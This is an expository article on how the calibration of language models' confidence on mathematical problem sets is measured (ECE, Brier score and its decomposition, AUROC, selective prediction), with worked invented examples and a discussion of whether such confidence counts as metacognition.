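# Calibration and Brier scores of language models on mathematical problems, and what metacognition means for a model

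## Mathematical problem sets, confidence and metacognition

A language model that answers a mathematical problem can also give a probability that its answer is correct. Researchers compare these probabilities with how often the answers are correct over many problems. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and the same holds at other confidence levels. Engineers use the comparison to decide how far to trust a model's confidence. Some psychologists and computer scientists also treat it as evidence about metacognition, which roughly means thinking about one's own thinking.

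*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical failure. Five friends watch 15, 19, 25, 21 and 11 superhero films over a summer. All five see five of the films together, three of them share another three, and the other two share two more. How many different films did they see? The individual counts add up to 91, and subtracting the repeats (20 for the films everyone saw, 6 for those three friends shared and 2 for the pair's) leaves 63. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers only, reached 91, subtracted the five common films, added them back and answered 91. The researchers then appended an unfinished sentence about its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model completed it with 90.

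One wrong answer given with 90% confidence proves little, because a calibrated model should get one in ten such answers wrong. Judging how accurate a model's confidence is takes many problems, and accurate confidence could still mean different things. Another version of the same model, whose training also rewarded accurate confidence, answered 76 to the film problem, commented that two of its own additions were "redundant and unnecessary", and gave a confidence of 30%. The answer was wrong, so 30% was much better than 90%. Someone else checking the solution could have written the same comment, so what looks like self-knowledge may just be ordinary checking.

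### The problem sets

Mathematics suits this research mainly because, as Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) note in *DirEAG*, the answers are often discrete and can be checked externally. An answer such as "91 films" cannot be partly right in the way a medical opinion can. Problem-setters also grade problems by difficulty, so a researcher can see whether a model's confidence falls as the problems get harder.

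Assigning a probability to a mathematical answer is odd, because the problem already determines whether the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues reply in a footnote that a solver with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain. For scoring, the probability is treated as a claim about how often answers given that probability are correct.

Much of the work uses MATH, a collection that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). It holds 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. In a typical easy problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to find how many different pairs he can choose (seven). Every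 reference solution puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares the answer in the model's box with the reference, using rules that treat 0.5 and 1/2, for instance, as the same answer. Six university students who had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator got between 8 and 18 right. The best language model in the 2021 tests scored 6.9%. Later studies often use MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, because it takes less computation.

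GSM8K is easier, consisting of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, 1,319 of them in the test set. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a good deal harder and has two 15-problem exams a year. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading needs only an exact match. Thirty problems are few for estimating calibration, but the problems are new every year. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 exams because they came out after the model, so it could not have seen the answers in training.

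Even a simple grading program has to find the answer before it can check it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), the grading program for MATH looks for a "Final Answer" label, then for the last displayed formula, then for the last number or expression. If it finds none of these, it marks the solution wrong, so a correct answer in an odd format can be recorded as a confident error.

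Omni-MATH, a 2024 collection of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, has finer difficulty levels than MATH. Many of its answers are expressions that simple matching handles badly, so researchers usually have a second language model judge whether an answer agrees with the reference.

Frontier models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, MATH and AIME. Even small models can do so on GSM8K, where a seven-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics got 90.6% right. Such high accuracy makes an overconfident model look well calibrated. The average gap between the Damani model's confidence and its success rate was 5 percentage points on GSM8K but 43 points on MATH-500, where it got only 59% right. The model was probably almost certain of every answer, so its confidence was close to its accuracy only when it got nearly every answer right.

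Models have more room to improve on olympiad problems. In April 2026, *MathNet* (2026), a set of 30,676 problems from 47 countries, reported scores of 78.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 69.3% for GPT-5, though stronger models have appeared since.

Open conjectures have no answer key. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model assigned a probability to each, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers discarded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 62%, and it settled nine, about 10%. The researchers required each solution to be written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They also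 compared each Lean statement with the original conjecture, because Lean can verify a proof of a statement that differs from the original.

### Three sources of confidence

*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reprints a problem from the 2025 AIME: find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. This means b + 7 must divide 9b + 7, which happens exactly when b + 7 divides 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70. Suppose a model answers 70. A researcher can get a confidence for that answer in three ways, illustrated here with invented numbers.

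One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. If the model gave "70" a probability of 0.97 when it wrote its final answer, its confidence is 0.97. For an answer of several tokens, Damani and colleagues average the probabilities. This measure works less well for a model that reasons at length, because the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final line. It then only has to copy that answer, so the probability is high whether the answer is right or wrong. A variant partly avoids this problem by asking the model afterwards whether the answer is true and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Both versions require token probabilities, which developers of commercial models do not always reveal.

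To measure verbalised confidence, a researcher only has to ask the model for it. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100" and explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean. If the model writes "Confidence: 85", the researcher records 0.85. Models tend to round these numbers, much as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the values from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some responses yield no usable number. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), extraction of the 0–100 score failed for 48% of GPT-OSS-120B's responses on AIME 2025.

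A researcher can measure a model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree, without asking the model to state a number. The researcher runs the same problem several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of runs that give each answer. If five runs give 70, 70, 49, 70 and 70, the confidence in 70 is 0.8. This takes five runs where a verbalised number takes one. It can work very well, but it does not expose an error that the model makes every time. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence differed from its success rate by 21.5 points on average, and agreement among five samples differed by 1.7. On GSM-Hard, a variant with larger and more awkward numbers, the difference was 59 points for stated confidence and 21 for agreement.

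Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between sampled answers can disagree about the same answer, and none of them is simply the model's "real" confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that token-based measures tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do, which suggests that models have information about their reliability that doesn't appear in their text. They also compare the agreement method to a psychological theory that people feel sure of an answer when the candidates that come to mind agree with one another.

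### Metacognition

In his 1979 article *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring*, the developmental psychologist John Flavell outlined the study of metacognition, which he described as knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena. In one experiment he cited, children studied a set of items until they were sure they could recall them all. When the children said they were ready, the older ones usually were, but the preschoolers usually were not.

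Adults also misjudge how well they know something. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe college students who were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of perfect recall. They recalled 49% of the items on the test.

Nelson and Narens also supplied the framework that most later work uses. They divide thinking into an object-level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring sends information about the work up to the meta-level, and control flows down from the meta-level to start, continue, change or stop the work. Either can exist without the other. They call a system that monitors without control "spylike", and give the example of a time traveller who may watch history but not alter it.

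The 76-film answer nearly fits that description. The model identified the faulty additions in its comment, and its 30% confidence is consistent with that comment. But the required format put the final answer before the comment, so the model could no longer change it.

Nelson and Narens treated introspective reports, including reports of confidence, as behaviour whose accuracy and errors can be measured. They did not assume that a report gives a true view of the process behind it, and studied reports as an optician might study a telescope to learn where it distorts. Researchers can likewise study a model's stated confidence of "90" without first deciding whether anything inside the model corresponds to feeling sure.

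Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, while metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. A person who answers a hundred questions, gets half of them right, and says "100%" after every correct answer and "99%" after every wrong one has perfect sensitivity, since anyone who knows the habit can pick out all fifty errors. But they are also heavily overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.5% and a success rate of 50%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the reverse case, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy. If the same person said "50%" after every answer, they would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence would not help anyone find the errors.

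The model that forecast its success on open conjectures was closer to the person who says 99%. It solved three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80% to 89% chance of solving, and two of the 42 it gave 50% to 59%. Khaitan and colleagues call the model metacognitively biased because its forecasts were far too high, but credit it with good metacognitive sensitivity because it solved a larger share of the conjectures it was more confident about. However, nine successes are weak evidence of good sensitivity, and the model did not solve the one conjecture it gave 90%.

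Researchers disagree about whether this sort of sensitivity counts as metacognition. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition for language models and note that many papers apply the word to any model that reviews and revises its output. Four views are worth testing against the evidence. The most permissive requires only that a model's confidence track correctness, however the model arrives at it. Researchers who borrow their methods from experiments on human confidence want to measure monitoring separately from mathematical skill, because a model's skill can affect the score its confidence receives. A third view, closer to Nelson and Narens, holds that confidence must govern action, so that a doubtful model checks its work, changes its approach or declines to answer. The fourth requires privileged access, meaning that the model must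 know something about its own state that an outsider given the same problem could not find out.

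## How calibration, Brier score and selective prediction are measured

All four views rely on the same few scores, which can rank two models differently on the quality of their confidence. In an invented example, two models attempt the same 100 problems and each gets 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Model B gives 0.95 to the 80 answers it gets right and 0.60 to the 20 it gets wrong.

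Every score is computed from the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers must also decide how to treat responses that contain no usable confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-choice questions, counts each one as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse mostly on hard questions. Other researchers drop such responses, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) do in the mathematical experiments from *CALIBER* discussed below.

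### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin the researcher takes the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and finds the gap between them. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |qₖ − cₖ|

Here wₖ is the share of answers in bin k, and qₖ and cₖ are the success rate and average confidence in that bin.

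All of Model A's answers fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Model B fills two bins. The upper bin holds 80% of the answers, with a confidence of 0.95 and a success rate of 1, a gap of 0.05. The lower bin holds the other 20%, with a confidence of 0.60 and a success rate of 0, a gap of 0.60. Model B's ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

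In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied this measure to image classifiers and found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old five-layer one but much more overconfident. They also drew reliability diagrams, which plot the success rate in each bin against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model B's diagram would have one point slightly above the diagonal and one far below it, but would not show that the upper point represents four times as many answers. Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where poor calibration in a single bin could do harm. Model B's maximum calibration error is 0.60.

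Model A gets its perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence, its average accuracy, so someone looking for its 20 errors would still have to check all 100 answers. The ECE also depends on where the researcher draws the bin boundaries, especially on small problem sets.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

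Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct answer given with confidence 0.95 has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.95² = 0.9025. Model A's squared error is 0.04 for each correct answer and 0.64 for each wrong one, so its Brier score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. Model B's squared errors are 0.0025 for each correct answer and 0.36 for each wrong one, so its score is (80 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.074. Lower is better, and B's score is less than half of A's, although A had the better ECE.

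Researchers like the Brier score largely because it is strictly proper, meaning that a model can expect its best score only by giving the probability it actually believes. The proof is short. Suppose that answers of some kind are correct with probability p, and the model gives them confidence c. With probability p the answer is correct and costs (1 − c)². With probability 1 − p it is wrong and costs c². The expected cost is

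p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = c² − 2pc + p = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on c. The other term, (c − p)², is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected Brier score has its only minimum at c = p. If p is 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.80, 0.1825 at 0.95, and 0.20 at 1.

The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between confidence and outcome would reward exaggeration. A model with an 80% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for saying 0.80 and only 0.20 for saying 1.00. Expected calibration error (ECE) is not strictly proper either. If a model gets half its problems right 99% of the time and the other half 61% of the time, its ECE is 0 whether it gives those two numbers or says 0.80 throughout. Its expected Brier score is 0.124 with the two numbers and 0.16 with the constant.

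Properness concerns only the confidence attached to an answer, and the Brier score does not reward solving the problem. A model that got every problem wrong and gave each answer a confidence of 0 would have a perfect score. Researchers who train models on the Brier score therefore usually reward correct answers as well.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into parts that separate calibration from the ability to tell good answers from bad. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. If all answers with the same confidence cₖ form a group with success rate qₖ, the group's average Brier score is (cₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ), by the same algebra as in the proof above.

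The quantity qₖ(1 − qₖ) is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. If a is the success rate over all problems, the variance of all the outcomes is a(1 − a). This total equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between the groups' success rates. The average variance inside the groups is therefore a(1 − a) − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − a)², and putting that into the Brier score gives

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(cₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

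Murphy called the three terms of the Brier score reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so a calibrated model has a reliability of 0. It uses the same gaps as ECE but squares them, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

Resolution measures how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. A model has good resolution on mathematical problems if it solves nearly all the problems where its confidence is 0.9 and few where its confidence is 0.7. The values 0.9 and 0.7 themselves do not affect resolution, since the formula uses only the success rate at each level.

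Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall success rate, not on its stated confidence. It is 0.25 when the model gets half the problems right and falls to 0 as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. It describes how hard the problem set is for that model.

Both invented models have an uncertainty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Model A has a reliability of 0, and its resolution is also 0 because it uses a single confidence level. Its Brier score is therefore 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. Model B's reliability is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.074, almost all of it from the 0.60 confidence it gives to wrong answers. Its resolution is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16, so its score is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074.

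B's resolution is the highest possible with 80 correct answers out of 100, so its Brier score consists entirely of miscalibration, which is fairly easy to repair. A researcher who graded some of B's answers would notice that those at 0.95 are always right and those at 0.60 always wrong, and could then read 0.95 as 1 and 0.60 as 0. This would lower B's Brier score to 0. The same correction would not change A's score, because A's 0.80 already matches its success rate. In general, this kind of correction removes the reliability term and leaves uncertainty minus resolution.

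A correction fitted on one set of problems may not work on another. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether the model's answers to trivia questions were right. On MATH-500, the classifier still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

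Murphy's formula is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. When researchers apply it to bins that hold a range of confidence values, its three terms add up only approximately to the Brier score.

### AUROC

The AUROC measures only whether correct answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. To compute it, a researcher pairs every correct answer with every wrong answer. A pair counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher confidence, as a half if the two are tied, and as 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average over all pairs:

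AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

With 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, there are 1,600 pairs. All of Model A's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 800/1,600 = 0.5, which is what random confidence would get. Model B has all 1,600 pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 1.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Fleming and Lau (2014) describe how to draw this curve in *How to measure metacognition*. Answers above a chosen confidence threshold count as confident, and each threshold gives one point on the curve, which plots the share of correct answers that are confident against the share of wrong answers that are confident. At a threshold of 0.8, all of Model B's correct answers and none of its wrong ones count as confident, so its curve passes through the top-left corner and the area under it is 1. Model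 A's answers all fall on the same side of any threshold, so its curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so B's would still be 1 if it gave 0.31 to its correct answers and 0.30 to its wrong ones. Resolution doesn't depend on the confidence values either, nor on whether correct answers get the higher ones. If B gave 0.60 to every correct answer and 0.95 to every wrong one, its resolution would still be 0.16, but its AUROC would fall to 0 and its Brier score would rise to 0.31.

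AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks answers, not on the signal's scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to both ECE and the Brier score, because models often state confidence on a distorted scale and because agreement among a few sampled answers can take only a few values. AUROC also works for signals that aren't probabilities. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in eight domains, including mathematics. After each task, the models rated several qualities, including confidence, ability and effort, from 1 to 10. With the effort ratings reversed so that low effort predicted success, effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Instead of ratings, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses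 the model's choices about whether to keep each answer and whether to bet on it, which together rank the answer on a four-point scale.

In real models too, good calibration and good ranking do not always occur together. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested the token probabilities of 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but had no detectable relation to calibration error. The best of these models, GPT-4 Turbo, is now very old, and none of the questions came from a mathematical problem set. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covered 80 models on a broader test that includes mathematics, and also found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good ranking.

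### Error rate against coverage

AUROC summarises a ranking, but someone who wants to use a model needs to know how many errors will get through at a given threshold. Under selective prediction a model's answer counts only if its confidence reaches a threshold t, and otherwise the model declines. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the result with two quantities:

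coverage = answers with confidence of at least t / all problems

error rate = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / answers with confidence of at least t

Lowering t from 1 to 0 traces a curve of error rate against coverage. Model B's error rate stays at zero up to 80% coverage, then climbs to 20% as the wrong answers are included. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so no threshold keeps exactly 80 of them. If a researcher breaks the ties at random, about 64 of the 80 kept will be correct, so A's accuracy is still 80% and its curve is flat.

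A common summary is the area under this curve, or AURC. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it by sorting the answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on down to the whole list, and averaging these error rates. Lower is better. Model A's AURC is 0.20 and Model B's is 0.022. Model B ranks its 80 correct answers above its 20 wrong ones, which is the best possible order, but its AURC is still above zero because the wrong answers raise the error rate at the end of the list. The AURC therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

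It also penalizes confident errors heavily, because an error at the top of the list counts in every one of the averaged error rates, while an error at the bottom counts only in the last. On a list of 100 answers, an error at the top adds about 519 times as much to the average as an error at the bottom.

Researchers compute the area in different ways, so values from different papers are often not comparable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes it from a sweep of thresholds and also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* starts at 10% coverage and measures the area under accuracy instead of error, so higher is better. Accuracy at a stated coverage is easier to interpret than either area.

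Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, since Model A is calibrated but useless for it and Model B is miscalibrated but ideal. In their own experiments, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems with a reward based on the Brier score and another with a reward based on the AURC, then tested both on MATH-500, GSM8K and BigMath. The Brier-trained copy had the better ECE (0.12 against 0.18), and the AURC-trained copy had the better AURC (0.24 against 0.26). At 50% coverage, the AURC-trained copy was also more accurate (76.4% against 73.6%). These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect from the argument.

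Still, calibration matters when someone has to choose a threshold without having seen any graded answers. Plaut and colleagues used a scoring scheme in which a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If the penalty is two points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Someone who treated Model B's confidence as the chance of being right would drop the answers at 0.60 and score 80 points. With Model A, they would keep every answer and score 80 − 40 = 40. If the penalty is one point, the threshold falls to one half, so B's wrong answers at 0.60 are kept and both models score 60.

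With some graded answers, a user would see that B is wrong when it reports 0.60, raise the threshold, and get the 80 points back. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 graded questions to choose thresholds that substantially improved their models' scores. Graded answers would not help the user separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones. But A's 0.80 is accurate for the batch as a whole, and if the penalty were five points, the user could correctly conclude from it that they shouldn't rely on the model at all.

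Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a procedure for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee that the error rate stays below a maximum set by the user. The procedure sorts a set of graded examples by confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps as many answers as possible while an upper bound on the true error rate stays below that maximum. On ImageNet photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% certainty that a classifier's top five guesses would miss the correct label less than 2% of the time, while still covering almost 60% of the images. Such guarantees require many graded examples. Even Model B's 80 correct answers out of 80 above a threshold fixed in advance would only show, with 95% certainty, that the true error rate there is below about 3.7%.

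### The Brier skill score

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), so scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates. The 7-billion-parameter model got 90.6% of GSM8K and 59% of MATH-500 right. If its confidence on every problem equaled its success rate on that benchmark, it would score 0.085 on GSM8K and 0.242 on MATH-500, though its confidence would be equally uninformative about which answers were right.

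The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing a model with such a constant forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it to judge models' forecasts of real-world events, where the constant is the share of events that happened. For mathematical answers, the constant is the model's own success rate a:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (a(1 − a))

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always forecasting a, and a negative score is worse. Since a(1 − a) is Murphy's uncertainty term, the skill score equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. Model A's skill score is 0 and Model B's is 1 − 0.074/0.16 = 0.54.

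Finlay and colleagues trained several versions of a 30-billion-parameter model and tested them on 1,000 mathematical problems with numerical answers. The table lists three of these versions alongside the invented models. The real models' skill scores are calculated from their accuracies and Brier scores.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
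| Model A (invented) | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B (invented) | 80% | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.166 | −0.19 | 0.528 |
| Trained to give confidence before solving | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.00 | 0.508 |
| Trained to give confidence before and after | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.23 | 0.797 |

The version that gave its confidence before solving is a real example of Model A. Its ECE is excellent, but its AUROC is almost at chance and its Brier score is the same as that of a constant confidence of 0.83. The version that gave confidence both before and after solving has nearly the same ECE, but its confidence after solving separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The version trained only for correct answers has the same ECE as Model B, without B's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. So ECE alone cannot distinguish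 a useless constant from informative confidence, and a model with a bad ECE may rank its answers perfectly or barely rank them.

The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Model B scored better than Model A because its gain in resolution (0.16) was larger than its loss in reliability (0.074). With different numbers, Model A could have scored better. Explaining why a model's Brier score is good or bad requires looking at reliability and resolution separately, or reporting ECE and AUROC alongside the score.

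A skill score of 0 would also be a good result for many models, because the constant forecast it matches uses a success rate that nobody knows until the answers have been graded. The model that forecast its success on open conjectures scored far below 0. Its average forecast was 62%, and its success rate was about 10%. The average squared error is never smaller than the square of the average error, so its Brier score must have been at least about 0.27. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.09, so the model's skill score was below −1.8.

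### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists studying human confidence arrived at much the same division. Fleming and Lau link calibration to metacognitive bias and recommend AUROC as one measure of metacognitive sensitivity. They call it the "type 2" AUROC because it concerns judgements about one's own answers, whereas a type 1 measure concerns the answers themselves. According to *Measuring metacognitive performance*, its main advantage over simple correlations between confidence and accuracy is that a general preference for high or low ratings does not affect it.

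AUROC measures sensitivity well, but ECE is a less exact measure of bias because it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Model B's average confidence is 0.88 and its success rate is 0.80, so it is overconfident by 0.08 overall. Its ECE is 0.16, because it is slightly underconfident about its correct answers and very overconfident about its wrong ones, and ECE adds the two gaps instead of letting them partly cancel. Average confidence minus accuracy is a better measure of bias because its sign shows the direction.

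An example from Fleming and Lau shows how bias can outweigh sensitivity in a Brier score. A woman taking a general knowledge test gets 60% of the questions right, and gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her AUROC is 1, because her confidence perfectly separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Her resolution is 0.24, the highest possible at her success rate by Fleming and Lau's own formula, although they write that more varied ratings could raise it. Her reliability term is 0.262, which makes her Brier score 0.262 as well. If she had given 60% confidence to every answer, she would have scored 0.24, which is better, even though her ratings would have shown no insight into which answers were wrong.

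When the psychologists Fleming and Lau interpret AUROC, they also assume that the experimenter keeps task difficulty roughly constant, so that changes in confidence come from within the person. Mathematical problem sets rarely meet this condition. On a set of mixed difficulty such as MATH, a model could get a high AUROC just by giving low confidence to problems that look hard, without being able to tell a good solution from a bad one.

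Xi and colleagues measured how much this matters, though on factual questions rather than mathematical ones. They sampled ten answers to each question and computed an AUROC that compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. This within-question AUROC was 0.65 for the classifier that used Qwen3-14B's internal activity. Across the two models and four question sets they studied, it was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the ordinary AUROC. Most of the classifier's apparent sensitivity came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

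AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task, even when difficulty is constant. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer meta-d′, a measure that compares a person's metacognitive sensitivity with the level their task performance makes possible.

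## The view that confidence which tracks correctness is enough

The functional view, the most permissive of the four, treats metacognition as an ability, like multiplication. A pocket calculator can multiply, even though its method differs from a schoolchild's. By the same reasoning, a model can monitor its own work if its confidence is high on its right answers and low on its wrong ones. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the confidence comes from an internal check, a rule of thumb about long numbers, or imitation of careful writers in the training text.

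Accurate confidence is equally useful for deciding which of a model's 100 answers to check, whatever produces it. Psychologists also have to infer metacognition from behaviour, especially in animals, which cannot describe their thoughts. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats waited longer for a food reward when they were more confident of a decision, in a pattern that matched the confidence reports of people and monkeys. They suggest that a language model's token probabilities can serve as similar indirect evidence. Anyone who accepts such evidence of metacognition in rats needs a reason to require stronger evidence from a model.

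The ability has to be metacognitive sensitivity, because a model like the invented Model A can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Calibration is a further merit, which matters when someone wants to read the model's stated confidence as the probability that its answer is correct.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind define metacognition by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. DeepMind had already adopted this principle in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and metacognition, so that researchers can test AI systems on each. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues place confidence calibration under metacognitive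 monitoring, alongside noticing one's own errors, and define it as accurately estimating the chance that a response is correct or an action will succeed. To score a system, they would give it and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then calculate the share of people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues also want to test each system as a whole, including its built-in tools. If engineers attached a separate program to a model to supply its confidence, the program's accuracy would presumably count as the system's. However, Burnell and colleagues list metacognitive control, such as correcting an error, as a separate component, so accurate confidence would be only part of metacognition. Announcing the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named metacognition as one of the five abilities that most lacked good tests, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these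 abilities.

### Early tests on arithmetic

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is one of two papers from 2022 that began much of this work. It studied models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. In one set of experiments, a model answered a question, and the researchers took the probability it then gave to the answer being "true" as its confidence. Without examples, the model usually gave probabilities close to 50%. With 20 examples, its confidence was reasonably calibrated, though the examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, but less on the word problems of GSM8K than on questions with short answers.

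In other experiments, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether it knew the answer to a question before answering. They had the model answer each training question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. A version trained only on trivia questions was already good at distinguishing the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.928. But its estimates were poorly calibrated, which gave it a Brier score of 0.194. When the researchers added arithmetic and two other kinds of task to the training, the AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042.

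GSM8K was harder, and the researchers left it out of both rounds of training. With the broader training, the AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752 and the Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.121. Kadavath and colleagues warn against reading much into the two Brier scores, because the model failed most of the problems and could score well just by giving low estimates.

Kadavath and colleagues came close to the functional view. They wrote that a model "must know something about what it knows" if its answers to questions such as "do you know the answer to X?" are calibrated. In a footnote, they conceded that the model might have learned how hard questions are in general instead of which ones it could answer itself.

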